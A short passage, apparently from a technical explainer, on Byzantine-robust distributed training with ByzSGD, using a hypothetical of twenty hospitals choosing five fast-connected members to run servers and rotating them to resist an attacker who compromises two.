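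All-to-all training suits small groups with fast connections that can't agree on outside operators. A group can also have only some members run servers. For example, twenty hospitals could all hold data and choose the five with the fastest connections to run servers too, which would keep ByzSGD's traffic at about 200 vectors per step. An attacker would then know that taking over two of those five is enough to defeat the protocol. The hospitals could make such an attack harder by rotating which of them run servers, but each new server would have to take the median of the old servers' models before starting.
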